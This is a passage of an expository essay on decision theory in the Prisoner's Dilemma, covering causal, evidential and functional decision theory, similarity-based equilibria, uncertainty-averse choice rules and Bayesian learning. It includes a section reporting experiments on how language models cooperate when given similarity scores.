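Lewis would defect however similar the players were, even if both were certain that they would make the same choice. On his view, when two copies defect and get 1 each, each would have got 0 by cooperating, because the other would have defected anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding claim about Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is certain to be right. Someone who takes one box is sure to get the million, but would have got more by taking both.

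Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such claims describe situations that could not arise. A CDT agent that takes both boxes and gets $1,000 from a perfect predictor concludes that it would have gotten nothing had it taken only one box. But that could only happen if the perfect predictor had made a mistake. Similarly, a CDT agent facing its exact copy evaluates cooperation by imagining that the copy does something else.

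They argue that this way of imagining alternatives also leads to bad decisions in other problems. In one of their examples, Death perfectly predicts whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. A CDT agent evaluates each city as if Death's location did not depend on its choice, so it acts as if it had at least an even chance of surviving. It therefore refuses to pay a dollar for a truly random coin, which would actually give it an even chance.

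Leslie (1991) argues the point against Lewis by imagining that a person has a perfect double in another half of the universe. If the person throws a stone, the double throws one too, so the person can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's act. He grants that it is not true causation but considers it just as good for getting things done.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these predictions and still deny that quasi-causing gives a reason to act. The two sides still disagree about which alternatives a chooser should compare, and neither can settle that by pointing to payoffs. The objection that nobody could get the payoff of 3 holds only for exact copies. If the players choose alike with probability p = 0.8, one defector in five gets 3, and the evidential case for cooperating rests only on cooperators' higher average payoff.

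### Similar players over many rounds

Two exact copies with the same history always make the same move, so their histories stay the same after every round. In the last round of a game of exactly ten rounds, two EDT copies compare 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, as they would in a single game, and they cooperate. The backward induction argument for defecting in every round starts from defection in the last round, so it fails here. Each EDT copy gets 20 in total, while a CDT copy playing against its own copy gets 10.

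This no longer holds if a copy can make a mistake. Suppose one of them defects by accident in the fourth round. One player has now cooperated against a defector, while the other has defected against a cooperator. Identical players may respond differently to these different histories. If both use tit-for-tat, each will alternate between payoffs of 3 and 0 until another mistake occurs.

Copies can guard against this by choosing a policy in advance. Since each is equally likely to be the one that slips, a policy for the round after a slip gives each player an average of 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one cooperates, and 1 if both defect. FDT agents can reason this way because they choose whole policies. If an EDT agent waits to see the history before picking an act, its own act may no longer be much evidence about the other player's.

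Past play can also remove the evidence even when nobody slips. A fact *screens off* a piece of evidence if knowing the fact makes the evidence redundant. Some philosophers use this idea to argue that EDT agrees with CDT in Newcomb's problem. In their "tickle defence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, an agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction. An agent that already knows its beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. Critics answer that an agent may know what it wants without knowing what this will lead it to choose. In a repeated game, however, an agent can learn about its own dispositions from its past choices.

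For example, suppose an agent believes it shares a fixed disposition with the other player, which is equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative. Each player independently cooperates 95 per cent of the time if the disposition is cooperative and 5 per cent of the time if it is uncooperative. The agent plays two rounds.

| | Before the first round | After one round of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
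| Chance that the other cooperates, if the agent does | 0.905 | 0.950 |
| Chance that the other cooperates, if the agent defects | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| Dependence Δ | 0.81 | 0.045 |
| Value of cooperating in this round | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| Value of defecting in this round | 1.19 | 2.81 |

After one round of mutual cooperation, the agent is almost sure that both players are cooperative, and a single defection of its own would barely change that belief. An EDT agent with these beliefs therefore defects in the second and last round. Exact copies avoid this because they run the same computation when they choose, so their choices match whatever they have learned about their dispositions. Agents can also sustain cooperation if their beliefs about their own policy and the other player's stay linked as they learn, in what are called embedded equilibria.

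### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) defines an equilibrium by the evidential comparison, instead of by what a player would gain by changing strategy alone. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of acts. Every act that a player might choose must be at least as good as the alternative, judged by the distribution's own conditional probabilities.

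If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that one cooperates given that the other defects involves dividing by zero. Spohn gets around this by considering distributions that give every outcome some probability and then letting them approach certainty. Give mutual defection a small probability ε, each of the two one-sided outcomes ε², and mutual cooperation the rest. Then

- given that a player cooperates, the other also does with probability (1 − ε − 2ε²)/(1 − ε − ε²);
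- given that a player defects, the other cooperates with probability ε²/(ε + ε²), or ε/(1 + ε).

At ε = 0.01, cooperating is worth 1.9998 and defecting about 1.02. As ε shrinks to zero, the values approach 2 and 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the rare departures from it are independent of each other, a player who cooperates has no reason to expect the other to cooperate, so the value of cooperating approaches 0 and the value of defecting approaches 1. In other equilibria, players sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect. Both acts must then be equally good, so Δ must be exactly 1/2. An outcome in which one player certainly cooperates and the other certainly defects is never an equilibrium, because the cooperator gets 0 and could expect at least 1 by defecting.

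An EDT agent's choice depends on what it thinks a departure from its expected act would indicate. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which an EDT agent believes that it would take $100 instead of $1 only if a cosmic ray disrupted its brain, which would require a costly check-up, so it takes the $1. An EDT agent facing its copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar problem if it is almost certain that it will defect and thinks that only such an accident could make it cooperate. The accident would not also affect the copy, so the agent's cooperation would be no evidence that the copy cooperates. Both copies therefore defect, as each expected. EDT leads copies to cooperate only if each regards its own cooperation as a result of reasoning they share.

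Spohn later argued, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. An ordinary causal model of a choice begins with the act and leaves out its causes. But an agent can recognize that its state of mind when it decides will cause its act, and can include that state in the model. If the predictor relies on the same state, the state causes both the act and the prediction, so an agent that evaluates the whole state by its effects will count the prediction among them. This argument is harder to apply to the twin dilemma. The copying caused both players' states of mind, but neither player's present state causes the other's, so the agent would still have to justify treating the two as changing together.

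### Policies that see how similar they are

The dispute about copies is over what a player already in the game should do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid this dispute by asking what policy someone should submit to play on their behalf. Each policy sees only one number, a measure of how different the two policies are, and then chooses an action. Earlier work let programs read each other's source code, which reveals far more than a single number and is harder to provide.

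In the simplest example, a policy is a threshold θ. Each policy receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy cooperates if its number is at most θ and defects otherwise. If both players submit θ = 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by a small amount t, hoping to defect occasionally, the distance becomes t, so the other player's policy defects with probability t. The player's own policy defects with probability 2t, because its number rises by t and its threshold is also lower by t.

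With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the player gains 2t from its own defections and loses 2t from the other player's. These cancel, so both players using a threshold of 1 is a Nash equilibrium. The other player's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's own. This ratio is the Δ of 1/2 from the evidential calculation, but here the player's choice of policy causes the change. A CDT agent can therefore submit a policy that cooperates with similar policies, even though it would defect against its copy if it chose an act directly.

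The equilibria depend on the kind of noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the equilibria with these payoffs are the pairs of equal thresholds no higher than the curve's peak. The players can then cooperate at most half the time, for a payoff of 1.5 each. Two policies that always defect are in equilibrium under either kind of noise.

Oesterheld and colleagues' main theorem resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. For any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The proof picks one policy for each player and a measure that is 0 if both players submit those policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part in the outcome when it receives 0 and punishes when it receives 1. Such a measure can support very unequal outcomes, and it hardly measures similarity. A further theorem therefore requires, among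 other conditions, that the measure treat the players symmetrically and rate no policy as more similar to a given policy than that policy's own copy. Under these conditions, in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

Their experiments tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. The networks played a more complex dilemma in which cooperating meant approximating one mathematical function and defecting meant approximating another. Each network received −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. The two networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other. The 26 runs that began from random networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Defecting is the best reply to a network that ignores similarity, so neither network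 could gain by starting to cooperate with similar policies.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against its own copy and against random networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this preparatory training, but lost part of that cooperation once they began training against each other. In 26 of the runs the pair settled into partial cooperation, and the average over all 28 was −2.77. So similarity could sustain some cooperation under selfish learning, but the networks needed the preparatory training to reach it.

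### Similarity scores and language models

Oesterheld and colleagues assumed that the agents receive an honest measure of difference. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models a similarity score and varied what it was supposedly based on. Nine models played the one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They sampled each setting ten times.

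Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, their behaviour varied:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in up to 70 per cent of samples at a score of 80, but not at all at the highest scores.
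- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

A score of 80 per cent is ambiguous. In some samples the models treated it as the matching probability and calculated expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. In others they treated it as the chance that the other agent would follow their reasoning, and assumed that it would otherwise act independently. The score is then the dependence Δ, and the threshold for cooperating is 50 per cent instead of 75. Kundu and colleagues use this second reading in their theory. They define an equilibrium in which no player gains by switching acts if the other player has probability b of switching too. A player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 3 − 2b, which is no more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 when b is at least 1/2.

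Changing the payoffs helps to distinguish the two readings. Raising the benefit of the other player's cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10 lowers the threshold for Δ to 20 and then 10 per cent, but the threshold for p only to 60 and then 55 per cent. When the researchers made this change, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated above a score of between 10 and 30 per cent, which fits Δ and not p. Cooperation also depended on the wording. When the instructions said how *different* the agents were, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero, and Claude never cooperated.

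The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Another language model checked this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing the agent's own payoff was prominent at every score, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. At a score of 100, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude instead gave the causal argument that defection dominates, both agents can see this, and so both will defect.

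Most models paid little attention to where the similarity score came from. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score reflected the two agents' agreement on one of ten tests, which ranged from moral dilemmas to sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that had nothing to do with either agent. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random sequences as uninformative, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100. These models were responding more to the word "similar" than to evidence about what the other player would do.

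The researchers then calculated real scores for each pair of these models, either from how often their answers agreed or by asking one model to judge the other's answers and explanations. The models played the dilemma with those scores. An average payoff of 1 means everyone defected, and 2 means everyone cooperated.

| Basis of the score | Average payoff, score from agreement | Average payoff, score from a model's judgement |
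|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, and when similarity scores were based on how often their answers agreed, almost all of them defected. But when the models themselves judged how similar they were on the same questions, they rated one another as quite similar and cooperated. This raised their average payoff, but a model that overestimates its similarity to a defector gets 0 by cooperating instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

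For comparison, Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports tests of language models in four dilemmas, scored from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation). Repeating the game raised the models' average score from 0.07 to 0.59. The best scores based on agreement reached about 0.72 on the same scale, but with other models and only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the models in the similarity study were fairly cheap, and stronger models may respond differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably.

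## Choice when beliefs are sets of probabilities

An EDT agent cooperates in the one-shot game if the matching probability p is at least 3/4. If it knows only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.95, it cannot decide using this threshold alone. It also needs a rule for choosing when its belief is a set of probabilities, and different rules can lead to different choices.

### Three rules

Maximin compares acts by their worst cases. Another common rule, Levi's *E-admissibility*, permits any act that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. A third common rule, *maximality*, permits any act unless a single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

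E-admissibility and maximality permit the same acts when there are only two, but with three acts, all three rules can disagree. Suppose an agent believes that the probability of drawing a red ball is between 0.3 and 0.7, and can choose one of three options: a bet that pays 3 if the ball is red, a bet that pays 3 if it is not, or a certain 1.4. At every probability in this range, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 1.5 or more, so 1.4 is never the best choice and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because each bet is worth only 0.9 at some probability in the range, so neither bet is better than 1.4 at all of them. Maximin selects it because the lowest expected value of each bet is 0.9. A maximin agent may therefore choose an act that it would not choose under any single probability it considers possible. E-admissibility avoids this problem and maximality limits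 it, but both often permit several acts, so the agent needs another way to choose among them.

### A single round

A CDT agent defects in a single round however little it knows about the other player. Its expected payoff is 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the probability q that the other player cooperates. Defection is therefore better under every distribution in the set, so E-admissibility and maximality both exclude cooperation. Maximin does too, because defection also has the better worst case. For example, if the lowest q in the set is 0.2, the worst-case expected payoffs are 0.4 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

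Lo (1995), in *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players*, proves a related result for all two-player games in which each player has two acts. Any equilibrium between maximin players in such a game contains an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so an observer who saw only their moves could not tell them from players with single probabilities. With more acts, caution can change the outcome and even benefit both players. In one of Lo's games, the second player does not know which of two acts the first will choose. It can bet on either act, receiving 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or take a certain 4. A player with a single probability would expect at least 5 from one of the bets, and so would bet. A maximin player takes the 4, and the first player then receives a billion. In the one-shot dilemma, caution cannot help the other player in this way, because defecting is both the safest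 act and the best reply.

An EDT agent's uncertainty is about p. Cooperating is worth 2p, so its worst case is at the lower end of the range. Defecting is worth 3 − 2p, so its worst case is at the upper end. If p lies between a and b, a maximin agent cooperates when

2a ≥ 3 − 2b, that is, when (a + b)/2 ≥ 3/4.

The midpoint of the range must be at least 3/4. When 3/4 lies strictly inside the range, each act is best for some value of p, so E-admissibility and maximality permit both acts.

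| Range of p | Worst case if cooperating | Worst case if defecting | Maximin | E-admissibility and maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Cooperate | Either |
| 0.6 to 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Defect | Either |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | Either | Either |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | Defect | Either |

The midpoint matters only because, with these payoffs, a rise in p adds as much to the expected payoff of cooperating as it takes from that of defecting. With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is 3a + 4b ≥ 5, which gives more weight to the upper end, b. An agent that puts p between 0.4 and 0.96 then cooperates, although the midpoint of 0.68 is below the ordinary threshold of 5/7 (about 0.71).

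A maximin agent can evaluate the two acts under different distributions, so it can cooperate for reasons that have little to do with its similarity to the other player. Suppose the other player cooperates with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 if the agent cooperates, and between 0 and 0.7 if it defects, and the two probabilities vary independently. The lowest expected payoffs are 1.2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. At the midpoints of the two ranges, however, the dependence Δ is only 0.4, and an agent with those single values would defect. The maximin agent cooperates largely because it knows little about what its own defection would indicate about the other player's choice. This cannot happen to a CDT agent, which uses the same q for both acts under each distribution.

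For an FDT agent, the important unknown is the chance s that the other player runs the same procedure. If the agent knows nothing about how a player with a different procedure would act, the worst case for either act is that such a player defects. In that case, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so a maximin agent cooperates only if the lower end of its range for s is at least 1/2.

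### An unknown continuation probability

An agent can also have set-valued beliefs about the length of a repeated game. Suppose that a CDT agent faces a grim-trigger player and knows only that the continuation probability δ is between 0.4 and 0.8. If it knew δ exactly, it would cooperate when δ was at least 1/2. Subtracting 3 from every payoff, so that 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 0, −1, −2 and −3, would not change that choice, because the expected total for each policy would fall by the same amount, 3/(1 − δ). If the agent knows only the range and uses maximin, the subtraction can reverse its choice.

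| | Expected total at δ = 0.4 | Expected total at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, original payoffs | 3.33 | 10 |
| Always defect, original payoffs | 3.67 | 7 |
| Always cooperate, 3 subtracted | −1.67 | −5 |
| Always defect, 3 subtracted | −1.33 | −8 |

With the original payoffs, both policies do worst in the shorter game, where defecting gives 3.67 and cooperating gives 3.33, so the agent defects. After the subtraction, both do worst in the longer game, where cooperating gives −5 and defecting gives −8, so it cooperates. In general, the agent cooperates with the original payoffs only if the lower end of the range is at least 1/2, and after the subtraction only if the upper end is at least 1/2.

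The zero point matters because the expected total counts every round that does not take place as 0. The worst case is therefore that the game ends early if the payoffs are profits, and that it continues if they are losses. To apply maximin to totals, an agent has to say how playing another round compares with having no further round.

Applying maximin to the average payoff per round avoids this problem. Cooperating then yields 2 whatever δ is, and defecting yields 3 − 2δ. Subtracting 3 from every payoff lowers both averages by 3 at every δ, so the choice stays the same. That choice depends on the upper end of the range, where defecting yields least. E-admissibility and maximality avoid the problem even with total payoffs, because they compare policies at the same δ. They permit both policies if the range includes values both below and above 1/2.

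### Probabilities that do not add up to one

Economists often represent Knightian uncertainty differently. They point to experiments that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, in which people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people have this preference whichever colour they bet on, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain that.

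The economist David Schmeidler developed *Choquet expected utility* to allow for such preferences. It replaces the probability distribution with a *capacity*. A capacity v assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and at least as much to an event as to any part of it. But the values of mutually exclusive events need not add up to the value of their union. For example, an agent might assign 0.3 to red and 0.3 to black, leaving 0.4 unassigned.

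To evaluate an option, the agent takes its lowest payoff as guaranteed and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the capacity of getting at least that much. If the possible payoffs are x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, the value is

xₙ + Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) · v(payoff is at least xᵢ),

where i runs from 1 to n − 1. A ticket that pays 3 on red is worth 0 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and so is a ticket that pays 3 on black. The unassigned 0.4 goes to the worse outcome each time. This is the same value that maximin gives if the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7.

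The agreement with maximin holds for any uncertainty-averse capacity. Rothe (2010), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games*, calls a capacity v uncertainty-averse if v(E or F) + v(E and F) is at least v(E) + v(F) for any two events E and F. The Choquet value of an option is then its lowest expected payoff over all distributions that give each event a probability of at least its capacity. Rothe also proves that a strictly dominated act is never rational in his equilibrium for uncertainty-averse players, so replacing sets of probabilities with these capacities does not make cooperation rational in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

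### Cooperating first and defecting second

Backward induction implies that two players who know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly twice should defect both times. Dow and Werlang (1994) showed in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* that backward induction can fail in this game if the players' beliefs are capacities. In their equilibrium, both players cooperate in the first round and defect in the second.

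In an ordinary equilibrium, each player's belief about the other is correct. A belief that leaves some weight unassigned cannot be correct in this sense, so Dow and Werlang use a weaker condition. They define the *support* of a belief as a smallest set of policies such that the policies outside it together have a capacity of 0. In their equilibrium, each policy in the support of one player's belief must be a best reply for the other player, given the other's own belief.

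With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is enough for a player to be sure that the other uses one of two policies, and to give the first a capacity of 0.4 and the second a capacity of 0. The first policy is to cooperate and then defect whatever happened. The second, used by a *reciprocator*, is to defect and then copy the player's first move.

| The player's own policy | Total if the other cooperates, then defects | Total against a reciprocator |
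|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Defect twice | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating first earns 3 against either opponent. Defecting twice is worth 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8, because the player counts the unassigned 0.6 towards the worse result. So the player cooperates first. If both players hold this belief, each uses the only policy in the support of the other's belief, and they are in equilibrium. The same holds whenever the capacity on the first policy is above 0 and at most 1/2.

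Cooperation is the cautious choice here because a player who defects in the first round risks losing the payoff of 3 it could get from a reciprocator in the second. Players in the 1982 reputation model also cooperate because their opponent might be of an unusual type, but they assign that type a single probability.

### Complete ignorance about irrational opponents

*Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* (Rothe 2011) gives a different source for the uncertainty. In Rothe's account, a rational player can work out what a rational opponent will do, but assigns probability ε to the opponent being irrational. A theory that picks out the rational policies doesn't imply which of the others an irrational player will use, so Rothe argues that the player's belief should exclude none of them. A player that is also completely averse to uncertainty evaluates each option by the worst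 thing an irrational opponent could do.

Under these assumptions, both players defect in both rounds. In the second round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In the first round, each player knows that a rational opponent will defect in the second whatever happens in the first, and that the worst irrational opponent will too. Cooperating in the first round therefore loses 1 and gains nothing later.

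Rothe then assumes instead that the player believes any irrational opponent is a reciprocator. Cooperating in the first round still loses 1 against either kind of opponent, but it now gains 2 in the second round if the opponent is a reciprocator. Rothe says that the probability of irrationality, ε, must be "sufficiently high" for cooperation. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the condition is 2ε ≥ 1, so ε must be at least 1/2. In the 1982 model a much smaller probability is enough, but only in a long game, where gains in many later rounds can make up for the risk of an early loss.

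Rothe thinks his equilibrium differs from Dow and Werlang's mainly in that theirs evaluates whole policies at the start, while his requires each choice to be optimal when the player makes it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because his variant keeps that requirement and still produces cooperation. Werlang's later paper, *A notion of subgame perfect Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, defines an equilibrium by backward induction and also finds cooperation in the early rounds of the finitely repeated dilemma. The set of opponents the player considers possible matters more. If it includes an opponent who always defects, that opponent is the worst case for every policy, and cooperating early cannot help. The belief that supports Dow and Werlang's outcome above excludes this opponent. Complete ignorance includes it, and so removes cooperation even though some uncertainty can favour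 it.

### What the players know

The two accounts also differ in how well their players reason. Dow and Werlang (1993) acknowledge, in an earlier version of their paper, that knowledge in their model "does not display logical omniscience", meaning that the players do not know everything that follows from what they know. Each player expects the other to maximize its Choquet expected utility, but does not work out from this what the other will do.

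Some of this failure is hard to see because of how support is defined. In the example above, the player cooperates only because it might meet a reciprocator, yet the reciprocator is outside the support because its own capacity is 0. If the support were the smallest set that the player is sure contains the other's policy, it would include the reciprocator's policy. No player with the belief in the example would choose that policy, because it cooperates in the last round, so the equilibrium would disappear. Rothe notes that other theorists have proposed different definitions of support, each leading to a different kind of equilibrium.

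Rothe's players do not have this problem with rational opponents, whose policies they know, but they know nothing about irrational ones. Rothe defends this assumption partly on the grounds that spreading probability evenly over the possible policies is not neutral, because the result depends on how one lists them. If the list contains only cooperation and defection, each gets 1/2, but if it includes two equivalent ways of defecting, defection gets 2/3. Adding a duplicate does not change a capacity that gives 0 to everything short of certainty.

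Such doubts have large effects in some games. In one of Rothe's examples, a player can choose a safe act that pays 0 or a risky act that pays 1 if the opponent makes its dominant move and −99 if it does not. The player takes the risk only if ε is at most 1/100. An argument that relies on the opponent avoiding dominated acts can therefore fail if there is even a small doubt that the opponent will do so. Backward induction usually relies on such arguments, so Rothe finds it surprising that it still holds in the repeated dilemma, where many people find it least convincing. It holds there because the worst an irrational opponent can do to the player is defect, which a rational opponent would also do.

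Complete ignorance is a strong assumption too. Rothe admits that people in experiments depart from rational play in systematic ways, which could justify excluding some opponents, and that a belief in reciprocators is as hard to justify as the unusual type in the 1982 model. A player that has watched people play repeated games has some evidence about which irrational opponents exist, so a reasonable set of beliefs lies between complete ignorance and the 1982 model's assumption of one unusual type.

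### When new information changes the plan

In a game of several rounds, players learn from each other's moves, so an agent also needs a way to update its set. One method is to update every distribution by the usual rule of conditional probability, known as Bayes' rule. Another is to keep only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what happened, and update those. For a belief that can be written both as a set and as a capacity, this second method gives the same result as the *Dempster-Shafer rule*,

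v(A | B) = [v(A or not-B) − v(not-B)] / [1 − v(not-B)].

Rothe uses this rule, which is pessimistic in his model. If a rational opponent would make the observed move with probability r, the player's new probability that the opponent is irrational is

ε / [ε + (1 − ε)r].

This formula assumes that an irrational opponent was certain to make that move. If ε is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the player's doubt rises to 0.18. If a rational opponent would never have made the move, the doubt rises to 1. The doubt never falls below its starting value, so an opponent cannot build trust by behaving well.

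Lo gives an example in which this kind of updating makes a player abandon its plan. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow. The player believes that red has a probability of 1/3 and black a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. It wins a prize if it names the colour of the ball drawn. Between red and black, it plans to name red, because its lowest probability of winning is 1/3 with red and 1/6 with black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. It updates only the distribution that made this most likely, in which black has a probability of 1/2, and gets 2/5 for red and 3/5 for black. The player now prefers black, although it could have foreseen this information and planned for it.

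Updating every distribution avoids the reversal in Lo's example, since red's worst case would then be 2/5 and black's would be 1/3. But it causes reversals elsewhere. In *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber 2014), an opponent goes left, right or out. The player moves only if the opponent has gone left or right, and does not know which.

| | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes right | Opponent goes out |
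|---|---|---|---|
| Player picks M | 0 | 101 | −1 |
| Player picks N | 101 | 100 | −1 |

Suppose the player is sure only that the opponent goes right with probability at least 0.98. Before the game, the worst case for either act is that the opponent goes out with the remaining probability of 0.02, so the player plans to pick M, which is better than N if the opponent goes right. Once the player has to move, it knows that the opponent did not go out. The worst case for M is now that the opponent went left with probability 0.02, which makes M worth 98.98, while N is worth at least 100. The player therefore wants to switch to N.

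Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. Lo cites a proof by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that no method of updating a maximin agent's set can prevent it in every problem, unless the set contains only one distribution. For players who maximize expected utility, Kuhn's theorem implies that a plan that is optimal in advance stays optimal at every decision point they think they might reach. Aryal and Stauber explain that this implication does not extend to maximin agents. An FDT agent that settles on a whole policy in advance may therefore act differently from a CDT agent that chooses round by round, even if they have the same set and face neither copies nor predictors. The problem does not arise in the twice-repeated dilemma, because defecting in the last round is best under every distribution. With more rounds, an agent may plan to cooperate for longer than it later wants to.

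One remedy is to require the set to be *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of its probabilities for what the player will learn with its probabilities for what is true given that information. In the example, a rectangular set would also include distributions in which the opponent goes out with probability 0.02 and, if not, goes left with probability 0.02. The player would then plan to pick N from the start. Aryal and Stauber show that this remedy can fail with three or more players if the players must hold the same beliefs about any third player and treat different players' moves as independent. Infra-Bayesian agents instead use an update rule that takes account of payoffs in situations that did not occur.

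### Doubt about the other player's altruism

Uncertainty aversion can also matter when players care about each other. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) studies players who value their own payoff plus α times the other's. Each knows its own α but not the other's. Hashidate claims that players may cooperate because they believe the other is altruistic enough, and that doubt about this belief can end their cooperation even if the belief is correct.

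With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, representing beliefs as sets of probabilities does not change a player's choice. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2α and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3α and defecting is worth 1 + α. The player therefore cooperates if α is at least 1/2, whatever it expects the other player to do. Beliefs matter only if the gain from exploiting a cooperator differs from the loss from cooperating with a defector.

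Hashidate's numerical example uses payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0. The player's single best guess about the other's α is that every value between 1/9 and 1 is equally likely. The player also considers other distributions, each with a penalty equal to a number θ times a measure of the distribution's distance from the best guess. The player acts on the distribution with the lowest sum of expected payoff and penalty. This is a softer form of maximin, and a low θ represents little confidence in the best guess.

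Under the player's best guess, there is a 64 per cent chance that the other player's α is above about 0.43, which Hashidate treats as the level that supports cooperation. The player acts as if this chance were 57 per cent at θ = 20, 36 per cent at θ = 5 and 1 per cent at θ = 1. The chance the player acts on falls below 50 per cent when θ is less than about 10.3, and Hashidate concludes that cooperation then unravels.

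Hashidate describes this calculation as an approximation because it ignores how the other player responds in equilibrium. For these payoffs, the paper's exact analysis implies the opposite, that pessimism about the other player should make cooperation easier. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate needs an α of at least 1 to forgo the payoff of 10 from defecting. One who is sure that the other will defect needs only 1/9, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 9.

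The claim is better supported when a player loses more by being exploited than it gains by exploiting the other. With Hashidate's other set of payoffs, 2, 1, 0 and −2, the exact analysis implies that a player with an α of 1/2 cooperates only if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is at least 2/3. If its best guess is 0.8 but doubt makes it act as if the probability were 0.6, it defects. Hashidate proposes testing whether equally altruistic people cooperate more when they are more confident in their beliefs about a partner. The exact analysis implies that they should in games like this one, but not in games like the first example, where more confidence that the other will cooperate makes defecting more tempting.

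## Bayesian learning of the other player's strategy

An agent that doesn't know the other player's policy can try to infer it from that player's moves. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each policy the other player might be using. After every round, it multiplies each policy's probability by the chance that the policy would have produced the observed move, then rescales the results to add up to one. It then plays its best reply to the updated mixture of policies, taking into account what it may still learn.

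### Three hypotheses

Suppose the continuation probability δ is 0.8 and the learner assigns probability 0.7 to always defect, 0.2 to tit-for-tat, and 0.1 to grim trigger. The last two start with cooperation, so the learner finds out in the first round whether the other player always defects.

If the learner starts by cooperating and the other player cooperates too, both can keep cooperating and earn a total of 10 each. If the other player defects, the learner gets 0 in that round, then defects for the rest of the game and ends with a total of 4.

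If the learner starts by defecting and the other player cooperates, the learner rules out "always defect" and now thinks tit-for-tat twice as likely as grim trigger. Both policies respond to the learner's defection by defecting in the second round. The learner's best plan is to cooperate in the second and third rounds. A tit-for-tat player cooperates again in the third round, and the two cooperate from then on. A grim-trigger player keeps defecting, and the learner stops cooperating after the third round.

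| Other player's policy | Prior probability | Total if the learner cooperates first | Total if the learner defects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.7 | 4 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.2 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Grim trigger | 0.1 | 10 | 5.56 |
| Average | | 5.8 | 5.94 |

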